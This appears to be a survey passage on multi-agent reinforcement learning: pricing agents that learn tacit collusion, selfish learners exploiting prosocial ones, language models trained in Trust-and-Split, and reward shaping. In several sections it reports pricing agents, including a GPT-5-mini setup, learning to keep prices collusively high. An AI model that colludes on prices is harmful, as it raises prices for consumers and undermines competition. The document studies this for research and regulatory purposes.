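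Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021) ran the fuller test in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*. They trained 250 pairs at each of eight production costs, from 1.0 to 1.7, with 20 possible prices. The average index in training was between 0.70 and 0.87. They then tested the policies in cross-play by matching each run with one that differed only in its random seed, freezing both policies and starting them from random prices. The average index fell to about zero over the first 1,000 rounds and did not recover with longer play.

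They also gave agents a rival whose costs differed from their training partner's. Competitive and collusive profits were the same at every cost, so agents only needed to adjust their prices. The index dropped by 72% on average, calculated with the formula that Lanctot and colleagues used for Laser Tag. Oddly, collusion broke down most when the new rival's costs were the same or almost the same. The index stayed higher where costs differed more, but mainly because the lower-cost producer made large gains, so the higher values are poor evidence of shared restraint.

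To see why frozen policies failed, Eschenbaum and colleagues mapped how a pair of agents would respond to every combination of prices. The two agents' last prices fully determine their next ones, so the researchers could draw each of the 400 combinations as a point with an arrow to the one that follows it. One trained pair could settle at a high price or at several other points, and a disturbance could leave the agents stuck at one of those others. A pair trained from another seed had learned the same high price and returned to it from any starting prices. When the researchers combined one policy from each pair, play could end in several places, but none was the price that both agents had learned.

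Trained agents do punish their rivals, but how they return to high prices afterward is a convention learned with a particular partner. Suppose that after a price war one agent raises its price only once both firms have reached 1.50, while another waits for 1.60. Each would recover with its own partner, which had learned to supply the right signal, but together they might never recover. In the original experiments, 92% of trained pairs returned to their usual prices from every possible starting point, but a policy that recovers this reliably with its own partner can still fail with someone else's.

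Agents that kept learning did better. Their index also dropped when they met a new rival, but not to zero, and it returned to a fairly high level once they had settled again. Even with unequal costs, each firm eventually recovered between 65% and 88% of the possible gain on average. Eschenbaum and colleagues doubted that firms could wait that long.

### Agents that cannot see their rival's price

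If the agents had overfitted to their partners' reactions, giving them less to react to should help collusion survive a new rival. Eschenbaum and colleagues repeated the training with agents that saw only their own previous price, which reduced the number of situations from 400 to 20. At the higher production costs, these agents still learned high prices, and the index with a new rival was almost the same as in training. Letting them continue to learn only lowered the index.

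A frozen agent of this kind goes through the same sequence of prices whether its rival matches or undercuts it. This makes it robust, because the rival cannot push it into an unfamiliar situation, but it also means the agent cannot punish undercutting. It cooperates indiscriminately, and a rival that learned to undercut could exploit it. Eschenbaum and colleagues paired these agents only with others trained under the same restriction.

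They concluded that regulators should worry most about firms that coordinate the design of their algorithms. Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) take a similar view in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, modeling collusion as coordination on the choice of algorithm. They also point out that exploration during training doesn't reduce the agents' payoffs if only the final prices count.

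### When firms choose which policy to deploy

Both rematching experiments used the trained agents as they were, but a firm could choose a policy that suits the rivals it expects and decide how fast that policy should adapt. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) studied this choice in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*. They trained 1,000 Q-learning policies in 500 runs and sorted them by how much they earned with their training partner and against a rival playing a best response. "Colluding" policies did well with their partner but badly against a best response, "robust colluding" policies did well with both, and "less colluding" policies gained little even with their partner.

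Each firm then chose a type of policy and a learning rate, and earned the profits from 10,000 rounds, equivalent to about three months of repricing every 15 minutes. Luo and colleagues never matched a policy with its own training partner. They looked for this larger game's equilibria, where neither firm could earn more by changing only its own choice.

When both firms had costs of 1, the index reached about 70% in an equilibrium where both chose colluding policies with fast learning, and about 50% in another where they mixed colluding and robust policies. Unlike the frozen policies of Eschenbaum and colleagues, these agents could rebuild collusion while they played. They did so within a commercially plausible time, which weakens the argument that relearning is too slow to matter. The result held when Luo and colleagues varied the learning rates more finely, so it did not depend on the firms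 agreeing on a rate. Pairs that had trained together exceeded 80% with little or no further learning, which suggests that regulators could treat instant collusion as a sign of earlier coordination.

Collusion weakened when the firms had only 3,000 rounds, about a month, and they shifted towards robust policies that needed little learning. The same happened when the firms started with pessimistic estimates of future profit, as if they expected their rival to compete. Lowering both firms' costs to 0.8 also reduced collusion, because it made undercutting more attractive.

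Unequal costs had the largest effect. When one firm's cost was 1 and the other's 0.8, collusion did not last. In equilibrium, the lower-cost firm mostly chose a less collusive policy that barely adapted. Against a random mix of the other firm's options, that policy scored 63 on the index's scale, compared with 48 for a collusive policy that learned quickly. The higher-cost firm mainly chose robust policies to protect itself.

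Calvano and colleagues had found an index of 76% with an even larger cost difference, when one firm's costs were half the other's. Their two agents used the same algorithm and trained together, so the lower-cost firm could not choose a different policy. Agents with unequal costs can evidently learn to collude, but the lower-cost firm may have no reason to deploy one that does. Luo and colleagues assumed that each firm knew the other's costs, and real firms might choose differently if they had to guess.

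A smaller experiment used the language model GPT-5-mini, with four possible prices and 50 rounds. Without a history of earlier play, it charged the competitive price unless the game began at collusive prices. Two versions given histories of simulated games against cooperative but robust opponents came close to full collusion, both with each other and with copies of themselves. The version whose history came from games against tit-for-tat could restore high prices after a long spell of competition by repeatedly trying them. Its cooperation survived a change of partner, although the history in its prompt had primed it for a partner that reciprocates.

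### Is the collusion genuine?

High prices can persist because the agents have not learned that undercutting is profitable. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) call this spurious collusion in *Algorithmic collusion*, a reply to work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, who had found high prices among agents that had no memory or cared only about current profit. Such agents cannot deter each other with the threat of future punishment.

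The reply traced the result to how the agents explored. Asker and colleagues had set all the initial estimates far too high. When an agent tries a price and earns less than estimated, it lowers that estimate and moves on to another price, until its estimates match its actual profits. It never tests prices at random, and it can settle before learning what undercutting would earn. When Calvano and colleagues used random exploration in the same market, agents without memory settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above the production cost of 1. Agents that had memory and valued the future still earned more than 80% of monopoly profits and punished price cuts.

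According to the reply, Banchio and Mantegazza found a related fault in learners playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. Learners without memory, which should defect, could keep alternating between cooperation and defection because they updated only the value of the action they had just taken. More random exploration led them to defect. According to *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), Abada and Lambin go further and attribute seemingly collusive outcomes to a lack of exploration.

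More exploration does not fully solve the problem, though. According to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), an agent cannot learn to collude while its rival picks prices at random, because such a rival doesn't respond to punishment, so collusion has to emerge as exploration declines. In some of the study's runs, more advanced algorithms reached collusion much faster than Q-learning did, and each agent's policy was a best response to the other's.

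Collusion can be genuine and still fail against new rivals, because two agents may deter each other with punishments that only the two of them can coordinate. Conversely, the agents that could not see their rival's price kept their prices high against new rivals, even though they had no way to punish a rival.

Researchers now disagree about the punishments. Epivent and Lambin observed that the original agents punish price rises as well as price cuts, which is odd if the punishments are meant to deter undercutting. Calvano and colleagues called this puzzling but still genuine punishment, since grim trigger also punishes both. Luo and colleagues found no punishments in their trained pairs that would be in the punisher's own interest to carry out, so the threats were not credible.

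Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced the familiar pattern of a price war followed by recovery, then examined the agents' frozen policies. They argue that the pattern does not prove that punishment causes the high prices. They say the punishment deters only a price cut that no profit-maximising agent would choose, and collusion lasts because the agents never try the cuts that would be profitable.

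The new audit's claims conflict directly with results from 2020. Calvano and colleagues calculated the best response to each agent's final policy and found that it would have earned only about 0.2% more, on average, than the rival's existing policy. They also saw both agents respond to a small price cut by undercutting the reduced price, which is hard to explain if prices were merely drifting back to a resting point. The audit appeared only in October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it.

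## What happens when selfish learners meet prosocial agents?

The pricing agents that could not see their rival's price had no way to punish undercutting. Prosocial agents often don't punish defection either, even when they can see every move their partner makes. Their objective also counts other agents' rewards, so cooperating is often better for them even against a defector.

### The reward-sharing threshold

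Take a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs a player $c$ and gives the partner $b$, where $b > c > 0$. Defecting costs nothing and gives nothing. Suppose that an agent maximises

$$U_i = (1-w)\,r_i + w\,r_j$$

where $r_i$ is its own reward, $r_j$ is its partner's, and $w$ is the weight on the partner. At $w = 0$ the agent is selfish, and at $w = 1/2$ it in effect maximises the sum of the two rewards. If it cooperates instead of defecting, its own reward falls by $c$ and its partner's rises by $b$, so its objective changes by

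$$\Delta U_i = wb - (1-w)c$$

This is positive whenever

$$w > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

The partner's move changes the agent's score by the same amount whichever move the agent makes, so it does not appear in the condition. An agent above the threshold cooperates with everyone and an agent below it defects against everyone, so no value of $w$ makes the agent cooperate only with cooperators.

With $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, the threshold is 1/4. The table shows the payoffs for an agent with $w = 1/2$.

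| Agent's move | Partner's move | Agent's reward | Partner's reward | Agent's objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Cooperate | Defect | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Defect | Defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cooperating improves a prosocial agent's objective by 1 with either kind of partner. Over ten rounds, two prosocial agents earn 20 points each. If a selfish learner replaces one of them, its best response is to defect every time. It then earns 30 points, 10 more than it would by cooperating, and the prosocial agent ends with −10, 30 fewer than with a prosocial partner.

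Continued training protects a selfish learner from a constant defector, but it would not protect the prosocial agent. Over these ten rounds, the prosocial agent scores 10 on its own objective by cooperating and would score 0 by defecting. Updates that increase this objective therefore reinforce cooperation even while the agent loses points.

This argument holds the partner's behaviour fixed, but in a repeated game the partner might respond to punishment. At $w = 1/2$, each extra round in which the partner cooperates adds 1 to the agent's objective, so withholding cooperation once would be worthwhile if it led the partner to cooperate in two more rounds. A prosocial agent could therefore learn to reciprocate. But if it trains only with other prosocial agents, its partners soon cooperate anyway, so it gets little practice at changing a defector's behaviour.

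### Free-riding in a group

Suppose the same payoffs apply in a larger group, where ten agents each play the other nine once and $k$ of them are prosocial and always cooperate. Each prosocial agent receives 3 points from each of the other $k-1$ cooperators and loses 1 point in each of its nine games, so it earns $3(k-1) - 9$. Each selfish agent loses nothing and earns $3k$.

| Prosocial agents | Each prosocial agent earns | Each selfish agent earns | Group total |
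| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 18 | – | 180 |
| 9 | 15 | 27 | 162 |
| 6 | 6 | 18 | 108 |
| 4 | 0 | 12 | 72 |
| 1 | −9 | 3 | 18 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

In every mixed group, a selfish agent earns 12 points more than a prosocial one. Each time a prosocial agent turns selfish, it gains 9 points, but the other nine agents lose 3 each, so the group's total falls by 18. When six prosocial agents remain, each selfish agent earns the same as it would in a fully cooperative group, and when fewer remain, it earns less. A selfish agent would still lose 9 points by starting to cooperate.

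A developer who judged agents by their individual scores would therefore prefer the selfish ones in any mixed group. If the developer kept replacing the lowest scorer with a copy of the highest, the group would end up with ten selfish agents and a total score of 0.

### Where prosocial training helps

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, argue for prosocial training in a different kind of game. In a Stag Hunt, each player chooses between hunting a stag, which succeeds only if both take part, and foraging alone. In their basic experiment, hunting together gives each player 2, foraging always gives 1, and hunting alone gives a lower payoff $g$, which the researchers varied. Each player therefore does best by matching its partner's choice. Selfish learners often end up foraging, because even a little doubt about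 whether the partner will hunt makes hunting too risky.

Peysakhovich and Lerer analyse agents that act on a belief $p$, the probability that the partner will hunt. An agent raises $p$ when it sees its partner hunt and lowers it when it sees its partner forage. With the payoffs above and the same weighted objective as before, an agent hunts when $p$ is at least

$$p^* = \frac{(1-w)(1-g)}{2-g}$$

The threshold falls as $w$ rises, because a prosocial agent also counts what its partner would lose by hunting alone.

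Suppose $g = 0$, so a selfish agent hunts if $p$ is at least 1/2 and a prosocial agent with $w = 1/2$ hunts if $p$ is at least 1/4. Both players start with a belief of 0.45, and each observation moves a belief by 0.1. Two selfish agents forage, see each other forage, and never hunt. If one agent is prosocial instead, it hunts in the first round while its selfish partner forages. The prosocial agent's belief falls to 0.35, which is still above 1/4, and the selfish agent's rises to 0.55. From the second round on, both hunt and earn 2 each.

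A more dangerous hunt can reverse this outcome. At $g = -2$, the thresholds are 3/4 for the selfish agent and 3/8 for the prosocial one. The same first round leaves the prosocial agent's belief at 0.35, too low to continue hunting, and the selfish agent's at 0.55, too low to start. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that more prosociality in either player always widens the range of starting beliefs that lead to joint hunting, and that hunting becomes the only stable result if one player puts enough weight on the other's reward. With these payoffs, however, that weight is 1, which means the agent ignores its own reward.

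The experiments used agents that learned by policy gradient, which adjusts the probability of each action directly instead of tracking beliefs. In the two-player game, making one agent prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial, though neither guaranteed success. With five players, the results depended on who played with whom. Making one agent prosocial helped greatly when the other four played only with that agent, but had little effect when everyone played with everyone. In another game, where the player who worked least determined the group's success, coordination stayed poor even when all five were prosocial.

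A single prosocial agent also helped more in some small-grid games than in others. In one, a player could pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matured, when picking it gave both players 2 points. One prosocial agent helped because once it waited, its partner easily learned to wait too. In a grid version of the Stag Hunt, the stag moved towards the nearest player and hurt anyone who met it alone. During early random play, the chased player usually met the stag without its partner, so even a prosocial agent learned to stay away. Making both agents prosocial worked better than making only one prosocial.

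The advantage of making one agent prosocial depends on how its partner responds to reliable cooperation. In a Stag Hunt, a selfish partner facing a reliable hunter gets 2 by hunting and 1 by foraging, so it learns to hunt too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, a selfish partner facing a reliable cooperator gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting, so it learns to defect. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn of this exploitation, and add that even in a Stag Hunt, an agent does better by being selfish if its partner cannot learn to hunt.

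Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested the same types of learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. For mutual cooperation, each agent got 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 5 in the Stag Hunt. All other payoffs were the same in both games, including 4 for a lone defector. One agent learned from its own reward, and the other, which the researchers called utilitarian, learned from the sum of the two rewards. Both agents kept learning for 10,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated the experiment 100 times.

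By the end of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the selfish agent was exploiting the utilitarian one in every run. In the Stag Hunt, the same pair reached mutual cooperation in over 55% of runs. In most of the others, the selfish agent still defected against a cooperator, though it would have earned 5 instead of 4 by cooperating. A prosocial partner thus makes cooperation the selfish agent's best choice in the Stag Hunt, but the selfish agent does not always learn to cooperate.

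Tennant and colleagues also tried a reward meant to encode conditional cooperation. Their "deontological" agent lost 5 points if it defected against a partner that had cooperated in the previous round, and received 0 in all other cases. This covered only half of conditional cooperation, because the agent gained nothing by defecting against a defector. The selfish agent also exploited this agent in every run of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

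### Mixed preferences in Cleanup and Harvest

If uniformly prosocial groups are easy to exploit, training agents with different preferences together might prepare them better. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, tested this idea with social value orientation, a term from psychology for how someone prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others. They express the division as an angle:

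$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right)$$

Here $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other players. The angle is 0° when the agent gets everything, 45° when it gets the same as the others' average, and 90° when the others get everything. Each agent has a target angle, and its training reward is

$$U_i = r_i - \lambda\,|\theta_i^{\text{target}} - \theta|$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for missing the target.

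This kind of prosociality differs from maximising a weighted sum because the penalty depends on how the group divides its rewards, not on how large they are. An agent with a 45° target, for example, incurs no penalty when everyone earns equally little. The threshold $c/(b+c)$ therefore doesn't apply here.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of the commons game where apples grow in separate patches. In some populations all agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around a chosen mean. The table shows the average total return per population, with an equality score in brackets from 0 (one agent gets everything) to 1 (all get the same).

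| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 0° | 587.6 (0.90) | −9.9 (0.16) |
| All 45° | 665.9 (0.97) | 1.1 (0.54) |
| All 90° | 1,552.7 (0.29) | 563.8 (0.41) |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764.1 (0.95) | 6.3 (0.38) |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,167.9 (0.76) | 1,938.5 (0.87) |

The uniform 90° populations produced large total rewards, but most of the reward went to a few agents. The two-player game suggests why. When the weight on the partner exceeds $b/(b+c)$, which is 3/4 with the earlier numbers, a partner's cooperation lowers the agent's objective, because the agent would prefer its partner to keep the reward. In a population of such agents, everyone would rather give than receive. McKee and colleagues found that most of their 90° agents did the work that benefited the group, while a few specialised in collecting the apples.

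McKee and colleagues also compared median returns, because totals hide this inequality. In HarvestPatch, the median was 27.8 for mixed populations and 15.8 for uniform ones ($p < 0.001$). In Cleanup, it was 14.4 and 4.2 ($p = 0.020$). They credit the diversity of preferences, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. They trained uniform populations only at 0°, 45° and 90°, so the successful mixed populations at 75° had no uniform counterpart. At 45°, the differences in total return between mixed and uniform populations were small compared with the variation between populations. The average preference may therefore explain much of the advantage. There was some evidence for an effect of diversity in HarvestPatch, where populations with a wider spread of targets had higher medians when the mean was high ($p = 0.030$), but not in Cleanup ($p = 0.30$).

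A closer look at one successful mixed population in each game showed a milder form of free-riding. Almost all members of these populations were strongly prosocial, with targets averaging 75° and a standard deviation of only 7.5°. Still, in both games, agents with lower targets tended to earn more relative to the other players. In Cleanup, they also cleaned less.

McKee and colleagues describe the policies from mixed populations as more general, but their evidence comes from how those policies performed within their own populations, with no selfish agent added from outside. Three years later, *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) still described the link between diverse preferences and success with new partners as under-explored. The Melting Pot benchmark, which places trained agents among unfamiliar ones, offers a more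 direct test of prosocial populations.

### When agents can choose their partners

Prosocial agents might avoid exploitation by refusing to play with defectors. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi found in 2020 that partner choice could lead even a population of purely selfish learners to cooperate, because defectors attracted fewer partners. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) later proved that two rules for choosing partners promote cooperation among policy-gradient learners, provided the population is varied enough. Populations in its model could still spend long periods with every agent defecting.

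In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) added partner choice to a population with mixed motives. They used nine types of agent, of which one was selfish, four were prosocial and four were antisocial, such as agents that earned a reward for defecting. Each population of 16 had eight agents of one type and one of each of the others. In each of 30,000 learning episodes, every agent saw what all the others had done in their last game, chose a partner and played one round. The payoffs were those of the game with $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, with one point added to each.

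Populations with a utilitarian majority ended with about 70% cooperation. The selfish agent in these populations at first cooperated more than it did in most others, but its cooperation fell to about 10% in the second half of training. Across populations, selfish and antisocial agents generally earned more points from the game than prosocial ones, so partner choice had not removed the advantage of free-riding.

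Whether partner choice can remove it depends on whether prosocial agents have a reason to avoid defectors. A cooperating utilitarian does, because a game with another cooperator produces 6 points in total and a game with a defector produces 4. A "kind" agent has no direct reason, because it earns the same reward for cooperating whatever its partner does.

Deontological agents are penalized for defecting against a partner that cooperated last time, which they occasionally do by accident because all the agents sometimes move at random. This gives them an incentive to choose partners that defect, since defecting against those partners carries no penalty. When deontological agents were the majority, they learned to select the most aggressive agents and cooperated with them. They earned the fewest game points of any type, while the antisocial agents they chose did especially well.

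Selfish agents cooperated most, close to 40% of the time, when the majority sought equal payoffs, even though this population was less cooperative overall than the one with a utilitarian majority. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to the equality-seekers' own behaviour, since they also cooperated about 40% of the time. The reward structure may also play a part. Payoffs are equal when both players make the same move, so an equality-seeker does best by matching what it expects its partner to do. If it learns to match, defecting against it leads to mutual defection instead of a one-sided gain.

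### Language models in Trust-and-Split

The agents in these experiments started with no knowledge of cooperation, whereas language models have learned from a great deal of human writing about fairness and trust. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) examined whether this difference matters. They used reinforcement learning to train several small open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in social dilemmas.

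One of the games, Trust-and-Split, has ten rounds. In each round, two players divide ten coins as follows:

1. Each player privately receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the two hands always differ. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values each coin at 1.
2. Each player sends the other one message, in which it may reveal its hand, lie or bargain.
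3. Both players state at the same time how many coins they want. If the requests add up to ten or less, each player gets what it asked for. Otherwise they share the ten coins in proportion to their requests.
4. Both players see the hands and requests before the next round starts.

The best joint plan is for both players to reveal their hands honestly and give all the coins to the one with the winning hand. That player gets 100 points and the other gets 0. Each player can expect to hold the winning hand half the time, so both average 50 points per round. If both always ask for everything, they get five coins each, which are worth 50 points to the player with the winning hand and 5 to the other, so both average 27.5 points per round.

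Piche and colleagues found that ordinary training led to greedy play. They had each model play against itself and update on its own reward, without accounting for the other player's learning. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with the moves labelled A and B, all the models at first earned more than constant defectors would, then drifted towards defection. In Trust-and-Split, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players before falling to the greedy level, while the Llama and Gemma models started low and went straight to that level. The trained agents usually told the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins, so their honesty no longer helped them cooperate.

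Piche and colleagues also trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from 2024, on the sum of both players' rewards, which corresponds to $w = 1/2$ in the earlier formula. A player with the losing hand gives up 1 point for each coin it leaves to its partner, who gains 10, so the threshold is only 1/11 and generosity should be easy to learn. They then paired these agents with versions of the same model trained on their own rewards. The table compares the average scores per round with those that simple rules would produce. The cooperator asks for all the coins with a winning hand and none with a losing one, and the greedy player always asks for all of them.

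| Pairing | Scores under the simple rules | Measured scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two summed-reward agents | 50 to 50 | 49.9 to 49.9 |
| Summed-reward agent and selfishly trained agent | 25 to 52.5 | 17.5 to 50.6 |
| Two selfishly trained agents | 27.5 to 27.5 | 27.5 to 27.5 |

Trust-and-Split has the payoff order of a Prisoner's Dilemma under both the simple rules and the measured scores. The selfishly trained agent earned only 0.7 points more than a member of a cooperative pair, but its partner earned 32.4 points less. The summed-reward agent scored below the 25 points that the simple rule predicts. A player that always asked for ten coins with a winning hand would average at least 25, so these agents must sometimes have asked for fewer than ten with a winning hand.

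The selfishly trained agents had learned by playing against themselves and did not need practice against cooperators to exploit them. The summed-reward agents could have noticed the exploitation, because the game revealed every hand and request after each round. But their training partners had learned to share, so the summed-reward agents had little practice with a partner that kept taking everything. As a remedy, Piche and colleagues propose Advantage Alignment, a method that changes the training update so that agents learn to reciprocate.

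## Does cooperation outlast the shaped rewards that produced it?

A shaped reward adds terms to the game's own payoff, as when each agent is trained on the sum of both players' rewards. Shaped rewards often produce cooperation among agents that would otherwise learn to defect. Whether the cooperation lasts depends partly on what developers do after training. They can freeze a policy and pair it with partners that never had the shaped reward, or remove the extra terms and let the agents keep learning from the game's own payoffs.

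Whether cooperation outlasts the shaped rewards can depend on whether the agents keep learning. Agents that have learned to cooperate unconditionally will keep cooperating if developers freeze them, but may learn to defect if they continue training without the shaped rewards.

### Guilt and envy in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Hughes and colleagues trained agents with inequity aversion, a shaped reward that they adapted from a model by the economists Fehr and Schmidt. The agent pays a penalty whenever it earns more or less than the other players. With $N$ players, its training reward is

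$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j-r_i,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i-r_j,0)$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets the penalty for being behind and $\beta$ sets the penalty for being ahead, which Hughes and colleagues liken to envy and guilt. The table applies the formula to the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, for an agent with $\alpha = 0$ and $\beta = 0.6$.

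| Agent's move | Partner's move | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff | Agent's shaped reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Defecting against a cooperator puts the agent 5 points ahead, so its shaped reward is $5 - 5\beta$. This is less than the 3 points for mutual cooperation whenever $\beta$ is above 0.4. Cooperating with a defector gives $-5\alpha$, which is always worse than the 1 point for mutual defection, so no amount of guilt makes cooperation the better choice. An agent trained on the sum of the two players' rewards would cooperate with both cooperators and defectors.

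The shaping has turned the dilemma into a Stag Hunt. With the numbers in the table, the agent should cooperate only if its partner is at least 50% likely to cooperate. Envy raises this threshold to two thirds at $\alpha = 0.2$, because being exploited then gives −1 instead of 0.

A selfish partner still defects because it prefers 5 points to 3, and an agent with the guilt term then does best by defecting too. Mutual cooperation therefore needs a partner with similar shaping. But a policy frozen after training only with cooperators might keep cooperating with a selfish partner and score 0 in every round, even though defecting would earn it more under its training reward.

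### Inequity aversion in Cleanup and Harvest

In a game with many steps, players collect rewards at different times, so comparing them step by step would produce constant penalties. Hughes and colleagues instead compared running totals that fade over time. If a total kept 95% of its value at each step, for example, the penalties for a one-apple lead at a guilt weight of 0.05 would add up to 1, the value of the apple. Their best results came from a guilt weight of 0.05 and an envy weight of 5. Because the penalties add up over many steps, that guilt weight isn't comparable with the threshold of 0.4 in the one-shot game.

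Each group had five agents, and the number with the extra reward terms varied. The guilt term worked well in Cleanup, where two members of each group regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, but only if most of the group had it. In Harvest, even when all five agents had the guilt term, they did only slightly better than selfish learners.

A simplified model in the paper shows why guilt requires numbers. In the short term, a defector earns $d$ and a cooperator earns less, $c$. If $x$ of $N$ players cooperate and $N$ is large, guilt reduces a defector's reward to

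$$d - \beta(d-c)\frac{x}{N}$$

Cooperating is then better when $\beta x/N$ is greater than 1. With a guilt weight of 2, for example, more than half the group must already be cooperating. The weight has to be higher than in the Prisoner's Dilemma because a defector here ends up ahead by exactly what it gained, while a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma gains 2 points and ends up 5 ahead.

Envy had the opposite pattern. In Harvest, one agent with the envy term was enough to make a group of five harvest sustainably. Agents in both games can fire a beam that takes 1 point from the user and fines the target 50. In a two-player version of the formula with an envy weight of 5, an agent that is one point behind has a penalty of 5. If it fines the other player, it loses 1 point but is no longer behind, so its shaped reward rises by 4. The agent therefore learns to fine players that get ahead by overharvesting,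 and those players learn to harvest less. The group loses a lot of reward to fines while this happens. Envy didn't help in Cleanup, where a fine doesn't directly make cleaning more attractive.

Hughes and colleagues describe their agents with the guilt term as "quite exploitable" because cooperation required a uniform group. That requirement is weak evidence of exploitation, because agents in a Stag Hunt also stop cooperating when too few others join in, and an agent that has stopped is no longer being exploited. Individual scores in mixed groups would distinguish agents that were exploited from agents that had stopped cooperating.

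They reported no test in which agents lost the guilt or envy penalty after training, but one experiment suggests what might happen. Delaying either penalty stopped it from helping, apparently because the agents had trouble connecting their actions with apples that grew much later and relied on an immediate signal. Without the envy penalty, fining another agent costs 1 point and brings no immediate benefit, so an agent that continued to learn would probably stop doing it.

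### Shaping that leaves the equilibria unchanged

Some shaped rewards only help agents learn and leave the underlying game alone. Potential-based shaping gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi_i(s)$, called its potential, and adds

$$F_i(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi_i(s') - \Phi_i(s)$$

to player $i$'s reward when the game moves from state $s$ to state $s'$. A designer might give a higher potential to states closer to a goal, for example, so that the agent gets feedback before it arrives.

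Suppose a designer tries to encourage cooperation this way in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with $\gamma = 0.9$. The potential is 10 after a round of mutual cooperation and 0 after any other round. While a pair keeps cooperating, each agent receives an added reward of $0.9 \times 10 - 10 = -1$ per round. If an agent defects once and the pair then resumes cooperation, its added reward is −10 in the first round and 9 in the second. With the second round discounted, the added rewards total $-1 - 0.9 = -1.9$ for continuing to cooperate and $-10 + 8.1 = -1.9$ for defecting once. The totals are equal, so defecting is exactly as attractive as it was before.

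In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) proved that potential-based shaping leaves the equilibria of general-sum stochastic games unchanged, and that any other added reward changes the equilibria of at least some games. In *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, Devlin and Kudenko (2011) had already extended the guarantee of unchanged equilibria from one agent to several.

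Potential-based shaping therefore can't make mutual cooperation an equilibrium of a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that it can still affect which equilibrium the agents learn. This could help in a Stag Hunt, or in a Prisoner's Dilemma with no known last round, where reciprocal cooperation can already be an equilibrium. If shaping led agents to such an equilibrium, neither would have a reason to leave it once shaping ended.

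Inequity aversion and reward sharing change a game's equilibria. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma where both players receive the sum of their rewards, which makes mutual cooperation the only equilibrium. He accepts that this may be a good engineering choice, but says designers should report it as a change to the problem, not as a faster way of solving it.

### Switching the incentives off

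*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) provides the most direct test of whether cooperation lasts after shaped rewards are removed. A planning agent watched two learners play and gave each extra rewards or punishments of up to 3 points. The planner learned which incentives would raise the learners' total payoff, taking into account how the learners would update their policies. After 4,000 episodes, the researchers switched the planner off and let the learners continue for another 4,000.

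The experiments used three games. In all three, each player got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a lone defector got 4 and a lone cooperator got 0. In the Stag Hunt, a lone defector got 2 and a lone cooperator got 0. In Chicken, a lone defector got 3.5 and a lone cooperator got 2, so each player did best by doing the opposite of its partner. The table shows how often both players cooperated, averaged over ten runs.

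| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never had a planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| With the planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| 4,000 episodes after it stopped | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

Cooperation lasted where it was an equilibrium of the original game. Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the Stag Hunt, so the learners needed the shaped rewards only to reach it. Cooperation almost disappeared in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where it is not an equilibrium.

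The Chicken result varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points. The learners' total payoff in Chicken fell only from about 6.0 to 5.7, because a defector and a cooperator together still earn 5.5.

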